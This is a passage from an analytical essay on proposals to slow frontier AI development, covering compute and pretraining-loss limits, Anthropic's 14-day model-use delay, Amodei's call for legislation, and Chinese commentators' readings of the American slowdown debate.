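The group favours the ceiling on risk in the long run because it would slow companies only when going faster is dangerous, but thinks it would take the most preparation and be the easiest for a hostile government to abuse. The computing rule requires publication to prevent cheating, since a company that disguised capability research as safety research would pay for all of it and then have to share the results with its competitors. The group limits the publication requirement to safety work because Chinese labs would read the results too.

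It responds to the worry about China by arguing that the United States could reverse a slowdown if China were about to pull ahead, and that China might choose to slow down as well in the meantime. This assumes that officials would notice in time, which is doubtful when labs keep their best models private. The group is confident that aggressive limits make sense once AI can fully automate software engineering, but its members disagree about whether to impose them now.

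In a November essay, Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He thus accepts the futility argument against a full stop but not against a slowdown. That is consistent as long as the slowdown doesn't use up the lead over those states. He also calls for a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

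Anthropic also went a little further on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had also delayed training. The 14-day wait is about a twentieth of the nine months that the AI Futures Project suggested. It is also short compared with a lead of four to eight months over Chinese labs, so Anthropic risks little against them, though two weeks could matter more against OpenAI and Google.

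OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each lab would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that the measure ignores reinforcement learning. R1 shows that this gap is serious, because DeepSeek built it from V3 without any new pretraining and it rivalled o1. A limit on pretraining loss alone would not have covered the step that caused alarm in January 2025.

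None of these limits had become law by December 2026. Legislation had largely stalled, and Trump had dismissed calls for regulation, although Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January (Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### Chinese views of a slowdown

Several Chinese commentators thought the American debate was really about China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, that companies were calling for a slowdown to stop competitors from closing the gap. "No company will actually slow down," he said, because each wants the others to slow while it keeps running. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy for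 international trade, blamed American zero-sum thinking.

These quotations come from the *Global Times* article that Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, republished. The three people quoted are trade and telecoms experts who don't build AI, and their comments in a state newspaper are not a representative sample of Chinese opinion. The foreign ministry was more cautious. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised fear-mongering and "vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive AI development, without saying whether China would accept a limit.

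Ma's prediction was a little too cynical, since OpenAI had delayed Astra in August and Anthropic later delayed its own training. But he described the incentive correctly. In Gan's model, the same incentive makes a voluntary promise about speed unstable, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

The Chinese complaint also conflicts with the American one. Johnson feared that a slowdown would let China catch up, while Ma thought it was meant to keep China behind. A slowdown by American labs alone would help China, as Johnson feared. Ma's reading fits better when the slowdown comes with other measures, and Amodei's plan did include tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Amodei's own reason for combining them is that the controls protect the lead he wants to use for safety. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to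 slow down.

Combining chip controls with a common speed limit also makes an agreement harder to reach. A Chinese government that accepted both would be agreeing to stay in second place, and it would probably want something in return. The obvious thing to offer is chips, but Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement while "holding the line on export controls".
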